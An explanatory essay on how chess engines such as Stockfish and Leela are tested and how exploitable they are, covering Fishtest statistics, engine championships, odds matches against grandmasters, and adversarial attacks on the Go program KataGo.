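Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the values of a and b that Stockfish uses. For a change meant to make the engine stronger, they are 0 and 2 in the short test and 0.5 and 2.5 in the long one. For a change that only simplifies the code, they are −1.75 and 0.25 in both tests.

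These values are in normalized Elo, which measures a gain relative to how much results vary:

normalized gain = 347 × (average score − 0.5) / standard deviation of one game

The constant makes the scale match ordinary Elo when there are no draws. When most games are drawn, results vary less, so a small lead is easier to detect and produces a larger difference on the scale.

### One patch through the test

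Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker* describes a patch from the period when Stockfish still used its hand-written evaluation in positions with a large material lead. In lines where the pieces moved back and forth without progress, as in a fortress, Stockfish slowly raised the lead required to use that evaluation, so that NNUE eventually took over. The patch made Stockfish raise this threshold faster.

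| Test | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Final log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 47,872 | 3,908 | 3,720 | 40,244 | 2.96 |
| Long | 73,616 | 2,326 | 2,143 | 69,147 | 2.93 |
| Long, repeated | 18,264 | 642 | 532 | 17,090 | 2.93 |

The long test compared gains of 0.5 and 3.5. The changed version scored 50.124%, and results varied by about 0.12 points a game, so the normalized gain was 347 × 0.00124 / 0.12, or about 3.6. A good approximation to the log ratio is

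games × (b − a) × (gain − (a + b)/2) / 347²

= 73,616 × 3 × (3.6 − 2) / 347² ≈ 2.93

Fishtest accepts values slightly below 2.94, so the patch passed. In ordinary Elo, the gain was about 0.9 points. The repeated test, against a newer version of Stockfish, needed a quarter as many games and measured a gain of about 2 points, mostly because of luck.

Tests are still this large or larger. Testing a new network in November 2025 took 130,720 short games and 51,144 long ones, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025). Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records a change to the engine's settings that passed two tests at a very long time limit, one of 78,172 games and the other of 44,360. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the developers used 3.1 million games played by recent versions to update the model that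 converts evaluations into winning chances.

### Errors too rare to detect

Suppose Stockfish makes a mistake that costs half a point once in 100,000 games. Its average score falls by

0.5 / 100,000 = 0.000005

Between nearly equal engines, one percentage point of score corresponds to about 7 Elo, so the mistake lowers the engine's rating by about 0.0035 Elo. In the short test of the November network, results had a standard deviation of about 0.26 points per game. With that much variation, the loss would reach twice the standard error only after around 10 billion games.

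A new mistake of this size would almost never make a change fail testing. Under the bounds for simplifications, a change with no effect on strength passes a single test about 90.1% of the time, or 89.9% if it also introduces the mistake. Even with a mistake 100 times as common, the change would pass more than half the time. Yet such a mistake, like the rare mishandled ending discussed earlier, could lower Stockfish's performance by nearly 200 Elo points against an attacker who could bring it about in half of all games.

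The mistake may lose even fewer points in self-play, because both versions are likely to share it. If Stockfish overvalues some blocked position, the opposing copy probably does too. The defending copy then evaluates the position as losing and avoids it, although it would have given that copy a draw, so the mistake may hardly ever affect a test game.

### Fortress patches that passed, and others that didn't

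Stockfish's handling of fortresses shows how much the decision to keep a fix depends on its effect in ordinary games. To help the engine keep fortresses, the developers once had it search further after certain pawn moves and captures made late in the fifty-move count. They removed this when the engine had only the hand-written evaluation. Changes to the rest of the engine then altered the idea's value, and soon after NNUE arrived it passed testing quickly, in 5,352 short games and 14,416 long ones, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200808-0633* (2020).

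Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* describes another accepted patch, which made Stockfish use NNUE more as the fifty-move count rose. According to its notes, the patch was meant to make Stockfish spend less time on fortress lines and more on critical ones. Both this patch and the one above passed because they improved average results.

Full fortress detection has done less well. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* says that the added strength historically hasn't justified the extra complexity. In the forum thread *Endgame fortress handling*, Vinvin recalled a patch in testing that gradually reduced Stockfish's evaluation after 30 moves without a capture or pawn move, but did not recall what became of it. Neither comment includes test results, but both are consistent with Crystal's fortress code staying out of the main engine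 even though it helped in the puzzle tests.

A developer who knows about a rare mistake can still get a fix accepted. In April 2025 a contributor fixed Stockfish's failure on one position. An early test estimated the gain at 0.04 Elo points, with a margin of error of 2. The fix then passed under the looser bounds after 401,556 games, although the patched version lost 164 more games than it won, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232* (2025). Fishtest showed that the fix did no serious harm, but people had to find the mistake.

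The developers also use some tests that don't depend on average results. By August 2026, their automatic checks included 61 positions in which Stockfish had to find a checkmate within four half-moves (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629*, 2026). A similar set of fortress positions would catch a change that made Stockfish play fortresses worse, even if the change gained Elo overall, but only for the types of fortress the set included.

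### Engine championships and unbalanced openings

Championships also test engines against opponents built by other teams. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) runs leagues in which the best two engines qualify for a 100-game superfinal. Games in Season 27 lasted over four hours on average, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025).

Engines this strong draw most games that start from ordinary openings. Organisers therefore choose openings that give one side a clear advantage, and each engine plays both sides. An engine outscores its opponent by winning with the better side and drawing or winning with the worse one. If the advantage is too large, both engines win with the better side, and the two games show little about which engine is stronger. The African Chess Confederation calls such an opening "busted".

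The table shows some superfinals from Stockfish's side, taken from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

| Season | Final played | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2018–19 | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 21 | 2021 | Leela | 19 | 74 | 7 |
| 24 | 2023 | Leela | 20 | 64 | 16 |
| 27 | 2024–25 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| 28 | 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 |
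| 29 | 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Stockfish has won 12 seasons in a row. Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)* says it has also won every main event of the Chess.com Computer Chess Championship, the other major series, since 2020. Stockfish has a growing number of losses, but it began many of those games in a worse position, so they don't mean it has become easier to beat from the normal starting position.

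Unbalanced openings help uncover mistakes by forcing engines into positions they would normally avoid, but they also stop a rival from steering the game from the first move. In the Season 27 superfinal, the engines had almost no freedom to choose the opening, so a team that had found a weakness in one of Stockfish's usual openings would have had little chance to exploit it.

### What a different engine can punish

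A rival engine with a different evaluation may correctly judge a position that two copies of Stockfish would both misjudge. It can steer the game toward that position and gain a half-point that a copy would have missed. Developers learn from such games. After Stockfish won one TCEC match without a loss, Chessdom reported that Stockfish developer Michael Chaly said the engine had still shown noticeable weaknesses and that he already had several patches in testing.

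Different opponents can also change the ranking. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports that Leela finished that event a point ahead of Stockfish. The two were level against each other, but Stockfish dropped more points against weaker engines. Something similar may have happened in the Season 29 league. According to a post in the thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), Leela scored 50% against Stockfish, but Reckless reached the final instead.

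Matches also expose faults that have little to do with judging positions. In game 43 of the Season 28 superfinal, Leela lost on time after shuffling its pieces for a long while in a drawn position, probably because of a bug in its time management, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). An opponent who could trigger that bug at will could have won without outplaying Leela.

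Rival engines are nevertheless poor substitutes for an attacker trained to beat one particular engine. Their developers mostly want them to beat every opponent, and a plan that worked only against Stockfish would earn few points in a league. The leading engines have also become less independent, since Stockfish's developers now train its network on Leela's evaluations.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have a stronger reason to look for weaknesses in engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engine help, so a player who only copies an engine's moves will usually draw with others who do the same. To win, a player has to find something that the opponent's engines miss.

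The 32nd world championship final ran from June 2020 to October 2022, with 50 days for every ten moves. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* counts 119 draws in 136 games. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 (97%) were drawn. In the 33rd final, the first 55 games to finish were all draws, according to a November 2023 post in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023). Games that finish early may be more likely to be draws, so the draw rate for the whole event could have been lower.

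Results used to vary much more. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Berliner, who later described the horizon effect, won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd on tie-breaks with two wins and 14 draws.

Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, claimed that engines still fall short at long-term planning in fixed pawn structures. *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* describes an example from his game with Osipov. Edwards wanted to force Osipov to advance a pawn one square before the fifty-move rule allowed a draw. This took him 38 moves, in a sequence that he said no computer would consider. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves. If he is right, he found a gap in the engines' planning and reached it from the starting position, but it wasn't enough to win the game.

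This is better evidence than the old matches between grandmasters and engines, because the players had strong computers, months to prepare and a title to win. A player who knew how to beat engine-guided play half the time would have expected about eight wins from 16 games, and nobody in the 32nd final came close to that.

It still doesn't set an upper limit on Stockfish's exploitability. Opponents could let their engines run for days, compare several of them and overrule them all, which made these opponents much harder to exploit than Stockfish playing at a fixed few seconds per move. Each finalist also played only 16 games in more than two years, far fewer than a trained attacker could play.

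The draws also depend on the starting position, because near-perfect defence saves most games that start level but can't save a lost position. A post in *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) mentions a new correspondence event with openings like those of TCEC. One of its players was glad to be in a tournament where 99% of the games wouldn't be draws.

### When self-play goes in circles

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that self-play works if a program that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. Testing each version against the last one relies on the same assumption, which may not hold in a game with cycles, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

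They give a simple example called the disc game. Each player is a point in a disc, and a player at (v₁, v₂) scores

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

against a player at (w₁, w₂). Suppose a developer starts with the point (0, 1) and keeps replacing the current version with one that beats it.

| Version | Point | Score against the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | |
| 2 | (1, 0) | +1 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | +1 |
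| 4 | (−1, 0) | +1 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | +1 |

Every new version wins its test, but version 5 is identical to version 1.

Real games combine cycles with differences in skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that cycles are most common among middling players and rare among the best, much as a spinning top is wide in the middle and narrow at the point. The paper also proves that long cycles exist in many games, using players who identify themselves through their first moves and then win or lose by arrangement. Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 such strategies. These strategies play badly, and the proof does not cover strong players.

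The evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments in which Czarnecki and colleagues sampled roughly 1,000 players for each of several small games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board. Most were search programs with different depths and random choices, and some tried to lose. The strongest players formed fewer cycles. In their account, a program that starts near the top, for example because it uses search, can keep improving against a less varied set of opponents.

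Human chess shows a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) drew on over a billion games from two chess servers and found that cycles were most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and rarer at high ratings. But the study measured players' strength by their ratings, which combine results from many games and opponents. A single unusual opponent who always beat one strong player would hardly show up in such data.

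Results in Go show a gap in this evidence. KataGo beats human amateurs, who beat an attacker that beats KataGo, so the cycle runs from the top of the scale of playing strength almost to the bottom. Sampling players of all strengths is unlikely to find such an attacker, because the attacker plays well only against its target.

Stockfish has avoided the kind of circling seen in the disc game. Version 17 clearly beat version 14 in the developers' tests, and Next Chess Move runs 20,000 games between each development version and version 14. The leads over version 14 have kept growing, which would not have happened if the accepted changes had only led in a circle. But these matches can't rule out a cycle that includes a strategy nobody has tried. Balduzzi and colleagues note that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better.

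Developers would have to train opponents to look for the missing strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues point to the StarCraft program AlphaStar, whose training included "exploiters" that tried to find weaknesses in the other programs. Neither Fishtest nor the championships have an equivalent. Adding exploiters would be a sensible next step, but it might not be enough, since new attacks on the Go program KataGo still succeeded after it had trained against the old one.

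## Grandmasters against engines at material odds

In odds games, the stronger side starts without a pawn or piece, or gives its opponent extra moves. This is a much bigger handicap than the somewhat worse position that championship openings give one engine. Grandmasters stopped beating top engines on level terms about twenty years ago, but they still win games and sometimes matches at odds.

A standard network learns from self-play games in which both sides start with all their pieces, so its training includes few positions where one side is a knight down on move 1 without compensation. A large handicap also makes an engine's usual way of choosing moves less effective. Its search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, and against the best replies a side that is a knight down loses whatever it does. The move that looks least bad is often an exchange leading to a simple endgame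 that any master can win. Against a person, a worse move that keeps the position complicated may be a better choice.

### Komodo's handicaps

Komodo was one of the strongest engines of the mid-2010s. In August 2015, it played the grandmaster Petr Neuman five games without two of its pawns and a sixth without one, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs*. Its best-known odds match was against Hikaru Nakamura in January 2016, with 45 minutes a side plus 15 seconds a move. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who co-wrote Komodo and now runs Leela's odds programs, set out the match's four handicaps in *Nakamura vs. Komodo*.

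| Komodo's handicap | Komodo's evaluation at the start, in pawns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black, without the f7 pawn | −1.5 | Draw |
| White, without the f2 pawn | −0.65 | Draw |
| White, without a rook; Nakamura without a knight | −1.44 | Draw |
| Black; Nakamura starts with four moves in a row | not given | Komodo won |

ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016) reprints Kaufman's notes on the games. In the third game, Nakamura outplayed Komodo for 14 moves and then, Kaufman thought, overlooked a way for Komodo to regain the material. In the first game, Komodo gave up two more pawns for an attack and later had a bishop against two pawns. Its evaluation put it three-quarters of a pawn ahead, but Nakamura had a fortress. Komodo had made the draw easier with an exchange on move 41, which Kaufman explained by saying, "Computers assume the opponent will see what they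 see", a poor assumption, he said, for a handicap game. He also said the fortress had prompted the developers to work on recognising such draws.

Larger handicaps seemed less promising at the time. A poster in the forum thread *Nakamura vs. Komodo* argued that with two extra pawns, the human only had to trade pieces and avoid gross errors to reach an easily won endgame. Komodo's successor, Komodo Dragon, later played three matches against grandmasters at knight odds, with 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move. It won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024).

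### Contempt and networks trained for odds

Leela's developers wanted the engine to take account of its opponent as well as the position. They began with contempt, which in its simplest form, described earlier, lowers the value of a draw. Kaufman, in *13 years of computer chess*, describes a version in Komodo that discouraged simplification. Leela's version adjusts the network's predicted chances of a win, draw and loss as if the opponent were weaker by a chosen number of rating points. This makes the most difference where the result is still open, so complicated positions gain more than simple ones. An early odds program used a setting of 450, according to the configuration that the Leela project (Lc0) published.

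Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) explains why these programs give up whole pieces. Removing pawns or granting extra moves changes the opening structure, and a missing pawn can reduce the handicap by speeding up the development of Leela's other pieces. When Leela gives up a rook, it is always the queenside rook, so that Leela can still castle kingside.

The next step was to train networks on odds games. Kaufman and another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, explain in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that a Leela network plays a piece down against a network that imitates human play, and the two never swap sides. The new network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other, which helps the search find moves that people tend to answer badly. About 100,000 to 500,000 games were enough to train each network because training started from a strong standard network.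 Starting from scratch would have taken millions.

The developers also test new versions mainly against human-like networks. Kaufman's experience suggests that this has not made the program worse against real people than against imitations of them. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) writes that giving odds to a 2500-rated human is about as hard as giving them to a program that is equal to that human in standard chess.

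### Search-contempt

A network that predicts human mistakes is of limited use if the search then replaces them with better moves. As Leela searches longer, more of its visits at the opponent's turns go to the opponent's best replies, so the simulated opponent gets stronger.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, stops this at a chosen point. The rule has three parts:

1. At Leela's own turns in the tree, search as usual.
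2. At each of the opponent's turns, search as usual until the position has received a fixed number of visits.
3. After that, freeze the shares of visits that the replies have received, and choose among them at random in those proportions, whatever the search later learns about them.

Suppose the limit is 10 visits, and Leela is considering a move that sets a trap. Of the first 10 visits, 8 go to a natural capture that falls into it and 2 to a quiet defence. Leela can expect to score 0.6 after the capture but only 0.05 after the defence. With the proportions frozen, the trap is worth

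0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49

If a plain alternative move is worth 0.15, Leela sets the trap. An ordinary search would shift its visits to the quiet defence until it valued the trap at little more than 0.05, then choose the plain move. The trap scores more on average than the plain move against an opponent who falls into it more than about 18% of the time, but only a third as much against one who always finds the defence.

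This explains a result that had puzzled the developers. Extra search normally makes an engine stronger, but at queen odds ordinary search got worse beyond about 800 nodes a move. Joshi measured how often each method won against one fixed opponent:

| Nodes per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

At 800 nodes the ordinary search misses some of the opponent's good defences, so it tries moves that a weaker player might answer wrongly. At 20,000 nodes it finds more of those defences and plays more like a normal engine, which doesn't suit a side without a queen. The best limit for ordinary search was about 10,000 nodes at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Search-contempt kept improving with more nodes because they strengthened Leela's own play while its model of the opponent stayed weak.

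Joshi doesn't identify the fixed opponent, and the exact percentages might be quite different against another one. The method also helped against people in online games, where Joshi puts the gain at about 150 rating points.

According to Mcgowan, a low limit on the opponent's visits caused blunders, so the developers changed the program to divide its nodes between an ordinary search and sampling from the frozen replies. After enough search, the program still stops playing tricky moves. He suggested having the imagined opponent run its own limited search at each of its turns.

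### The matches

The table shows the main results against Leela's odds programs. A time limit of 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move. The last column shows the human side's points.

| Date | Human side | Odds | Time limit | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | Knight | 5+3, 3+2 and 3+1 | 7 of 10 |
| 2024 | Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 3 of 18 |
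| December 2024 | Liang | Knight | From 10+5 to 3+2 | 4½ of 14 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 4½ of 8 |
| January 2025 | Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | ½ of 9 |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 2 of 16 |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 4½ of 14 |
| November 2025 | Players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 9 of 31 |
| March 2026 | Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 20 of 34 |

David Navara played against a standard network with its contempt setting on. Nine months later Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same, played against a network trained for odds games. At 3+2, Navara scored 4½ out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10, according to Lc0's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The difference corresponds to more than 400 rating points, but it rests on only 16 games, and Navara had prepared unusually well. Still, it fits Lenderman's heavy loss to an odds network in an unofficial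 match.

According to Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, the match was to end when either side had won six games, and Liang could ask to change the time limit after every two games. He lost six games, all at 3+2. In the four slower games, he won one and drew three.

Nakamura's 2 out of 16 at knight odds was better than other leading players had managed. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that top-50 players had scored 4% in 80 earlier games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura then expected rook odds to be much easier. His score rose from 12.5% to 32% in 14 games at rook odds, although he also moved first in 8 of them.

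### The slow games in Jerusalem

The Jerusalem event tested whether more thinking time would help humans at rook odds. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 19 players who met at a chess club on 29 November 2025 and mostly used real boards, entering their moves online. Playing together in a club made cheating much harder than in ordinary online games. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed in up to 12 games at once.

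Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its human opponents had an average rating of 2166, so this score gives Leela a performance rating of about 2321. That figure may be too low, because most of the opponents were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings.

In blitz games at 3+2 against members of the world's top 50, the same program had achieved a performance rating of 2909. According to Lc0, slow games lower the program's level by about 600 points. The two groups of opponents were very different, however, and the real gap is smaller if the Jerusalem players were underrated. By Lc0's estimate, a player in slow games needs a rating of about 2400 to break even at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

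### The blitz challenges of 2026

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat LeelaQueenForKnight over 30 consecutive games. Leela starts without its queen and the human without one knight. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly with three minutes a side and no added time. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. Over 400 games followed at this time control, and several grandmasters failed to win the prize.

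Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating was over 2700, lost more than he won on his first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14. The next best was the International Master Felix Xie, who lost 25 to 32. In early 2024 the Lc0 project estimated this program's rating at roughly 2250 on Lichess's rapid scale. In 2026 Kaufman estimated it at about 2800 on the blitz scale. The scales differ, but the program has clearly improved a lot.

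In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected that blitz results prove little because people easily overlook simple things at that speed, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that few titled players would play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect at slower time limits. He accepted that the program's level would be several hundred points lower in long games. Whittington's criticism is fair if the question is how much material a grandmaster needs to be sure of winning, since the same players would presumably have won easily with an hour each.

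A second challenge, in which Leela gives up both knights, opened on 21 March 2026 with three minutes a side and no added time. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published its result or that of any later large odds event.

### What the human players learned

Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of Leela's odds games. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, lists the five principles he took from them:

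- Keep the king safe.
- Exchange queens when possible.
- Keep positions simple and quiet.
- Avoid weaknesses.
- Watch the clock.

Exchanges help the side with more material because an extra piece counts for more when fewer pieces remain. Kaufman makes the same point from Leela's side, saying it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The five winners in Jerusalem also simplified into won endgames, which was difficult. Every human who won scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, which compares each move with Stockfish's choice, and some players scored over 90% and lost.

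Having more time helped grandmasters at least as much as any plan did. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, rated 2473, beat Leela 4½–3½ with an hour for each game. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) reproduces Kaufman's account of that match and his report that Fabiano Caruana, the world number two, lost 8½–½ at 3+2 a day after it ended. The developers had raised Leela's node limit from 20,000 to 30,000 after Benjamin's first three games, which may have helped it slightly against Caruana, but the time limit is still the obvious explanation for most of the difference. Even small amounts of time mattered in the queen-for-knight games, where the program performed over 100 points better without the extra second per move.

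The third discovery was that Leela readily repeats moves. Its settings assume the human is strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. When the opening goes badly, Leela's expected score from playing on falls below the value of a draw, so it allows a repetition. In Jerusalem the weaker players tended to accept these draws while the stronger ones played on, so Leela's performance rating was higher against titled players (2417) than against the whole group.

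An amateur, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, exploited this readiness most directly. In July 2025 he posted three draws against Leela at rook odds and 3+2 in the thread about Nakamura's match. He locked the pawns and then mostly moved his king between g1 and h1. Leela manoeuvred behind the pawns, for more than 100 moves in the longest game, and eventually repeated the position. Three games are too few to establish a rate, but the program had just beaten Nakamura 9½–4½.

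Leela also benefited from blocked positions. In the queen-for-knight challenge, where it played without its queen, it often aimed for them because the human could then make progress only by giving back material. People had once used the same method to hold off stronger engines. Human players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela in the challenge.

### Why losing at odds isn't an exploit

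The side that starts a knight down almost certainly loses with perfect play. Nobody has proved this, but strong engines evaluate the position as lost and no strong player doubts it. If the position is lost, no result can be worse than the value of the game, so every program playing that side has zero exploitability, even one that resigns on move 1. The same is true for the second player in Connect Four.

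Benjamin's two wins revealed no hidden weakness in Leela, because he started from a winning position and kept it. Restrepo's draws are even further from being exploits, since Leela gained half a point from a lost position. The draws were repeatable and came from a predictable habit, but they were possible because Restrepo fell short of perfect play.

At the smaller handicap of playing without its f2 pawn, Komodo's evaluation put it only 0.65 pawns behind, and perfect play from there may well lead to a draw. If Nakamura had found a way to win repeatedly from that position, it could have been an exploit. But he played only one game at each handicap, and Komodo lost none of the four.

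### What a program gives up by setting traps

A program that sets traps makes some moves that a perfect opponent would punish. This does no harm in a lost position, but in a level one it can turn a draw into a loss. Joshi gives an example from a self-play game in ordinary chess, with the opponent's replies frozen after five visits. The position was balanced, and the best move was a quiet rook move. Search-contempt pushed a pawn instead, because the network rated the resulting position as even. A proper evaluation was −0.82, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss.

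Joshi's self-play games show the same drawback on a larger scale. Most games were draws with ordinary search at 1,000 nodes a move. Lowering the limit to about five visits made decisive games roughly as common as draws, because both sides were making refutable moves. An attacker trained against such a program could learn to tempt it into unsound moves and refute them. That would be a real exploit, probably easier to find than any against standard Leela, but nobody seems to have tried it.

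Kaufman disputes that the odds programs do well only against people. He argues that avoiding exchanges is the right strategy for the weaker side against any opponent. In tests against human-like networks, the odds programs were far better at odds play than normal engines, and he expects a smaller but still clear advantage against traditional engines. Even if he is right, his argument concerns games that start a piece down, so it doesn't show that the trap-setting versions are sound from the normal starting position.

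The odds results are also weak evidence about standard Leela's worst case, because the programs that beat Caruana and Nakamura used different networks, different settings and usually a different search. If anything, the failure of ordinary search at queen odds is more encouraging. Its results got worse as the search grew from 800 to 20,000 nodes, probably because it stopped choosing moves that a good reply would refute. That makes an engine worse at tricking people but also harder to trick, at least into mistakes that a search of this size can find.

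Joshi also suggests using search-contempt in training for ordinary chess. The method steers play toward positions that the network misjudges at first but evaluates better after more search, so self-play with it exposes the engine's own errors, which training could then correct. In a 100-game match, a version tuned to produce varied training games beat one that relied on random move choices by 37 wins to 17, with 46 draws. Joshi has not yet trained a network on such games or tested whether one would be harder to exploit.

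## Why no Go-style exploit has been found in chess

Nobody has shown that a full-strength chess engine loses repeatedly to a plan that a weak player could carry out. KataGo, a Go program that was also far stronger than any human, did lose that way. Either chess engines are harder to exploit than Go programs, or nobody has looked hard enough.

### What people have tried

Researchers have hardly looked for such an exploit in chess. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against their own AlphaZero-style chess program, but it failed against the later versions. Their method did much better at Go. Wang and colleagues report that it beat an AlphaZero-style Go program in 90% of games when the program didn't search, and in 65% when the program used 800 visits a move and was at least as strong as a top-200 professional. This isn't a fair comparison of the two games, because the chess attacker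 never won often enough to learn.

In xutw21's Reddit thread about the attack on KataGo, a member of the team behind the attack wrote that they planned to try Leela Chess Zero in future work. The main follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), studied only Go. As of October 2026, no paper, student project or forum report seems to describe an attacker trained against Leela at any number of nodes, against Stockfish, or against a strong chess network without search. In the closest work, Fluri and colleagues searched for positions that Leela misjudges, without playing games.

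### Why Go networks misjudge circular groups

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, cannot be captured. When two players are trying to capture each other's groups and neither group has eyes, the player whose group has more liberties usually wins.

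The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small enemy group with a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offers an explanation in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. The easiest way for such a network to count liberties is to add each stone's liberties to the count arriving from one side and pass the total on. This gives the right total for a line of stones, where the counting stops at the ends, but in a ring the network can keep adding the same liberties because there is no end to stop at.

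Suppose KataGo's ring has 4 liberties and the attacker's group around it has 6, so KataGo is losing the capturing race. But if the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets 8 and rates the ring as safe.

Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they appear in almost every game and a few layers of the network can cover the whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that even then the ring often survives for other reasons, so the faulty count still gives the right answer. Self-play therefore gave the network almost no training toward a better method.

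Wu has good evidence that the ring itself matters. When he edited positions to break the ring, the error disappeared, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. Other teams' separately trained engines, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo, badly misjudged the same kind of position. After a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games began with rings already on the board, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, though less sure of the details.

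Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution caused the error by training a Go program with a transformer, a type of network in which distant points can exchange information directly. The program played at a strong professional level, but an attacker retrained against it won 78% of games when the program searched 65,536 visits a move, according to the project's page *Vision transformer*. The error therefore doesn't require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, because a program that plays only itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake. This fits the other half of Wu's explanation, that large rings are too rare in training.

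A similar exploit in chess would need a rule of thumb that works in nearly all self-play games, fails badly in a few, and fails in positions an opponent can reach. Engines' habit of overvaluing extra material in fortresses has the first two features. At least five reasons could explain why nobody has found an error with all three.

### Nobody has made a comparable effort

The attack on KataGo used about 2,200 GPU-days, equivalent to running one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, for roughly six years. Adam Gleave, who helped develop the attack, later recalled that the team had considered cancelling the training run a few days before the attacker suddenly started to learn.

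In Go, knowing about a weakness wasn't enough to exploit it. A couple of years before the exploit, Wu had found that networks often misjudged large rings, but nobody had built a program to aim for them. Chess may be at the same stage. People know that engines misjudge fortresses, but nobody has trained an attacker to reach them.

If chess has no known exploit only because few people have looked for one, an attack on Leela using a similar amount of compute should succeed. One reason to doubt that explanation is that the Go team's first exploit took only 20 GPU-days to train. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Leela's code and networks have been public for years, so a hobbyist could have tried something similar. But people rarely publish failed attempts, and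 nobody may have tried.

Lack of effort is enough to explain why nobody knows of an exploit. It doesn't tell us whether one exists.

### Search corrects most mistakes in chess

A chess mistake often loses material or allows checkmate within a few moves, so search can find it. A large ring of stones in Go may look safe for much longer. *Vision transformer* describes a game in which a transformer-based relative of KataGo completed its ring on move 248, could no longer save it by move 283, and lost it on move 335. A search keeps getting the same wrong evaluation until it reaches the capture, or an earlier position that the network correctly evaluates as dangerous.

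The three known exploits in Go fit this explanation. The passing trick stops working once KataGo uses even a little search, according to *Pass attack*. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective as KataGo searched more, because the damage appears within two or three moves and search can find it. The ring attack still won 72% of games at ten million visits a move.

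If chess errors are mostly like the passing and gift errors, an attacker should beat Leela when it plays without search, but fail as it searches more nodes. The evidence from puzzles supports this, since a search of about 2,000 nodes found nearly all the winning moves that Leela's network had rejected.

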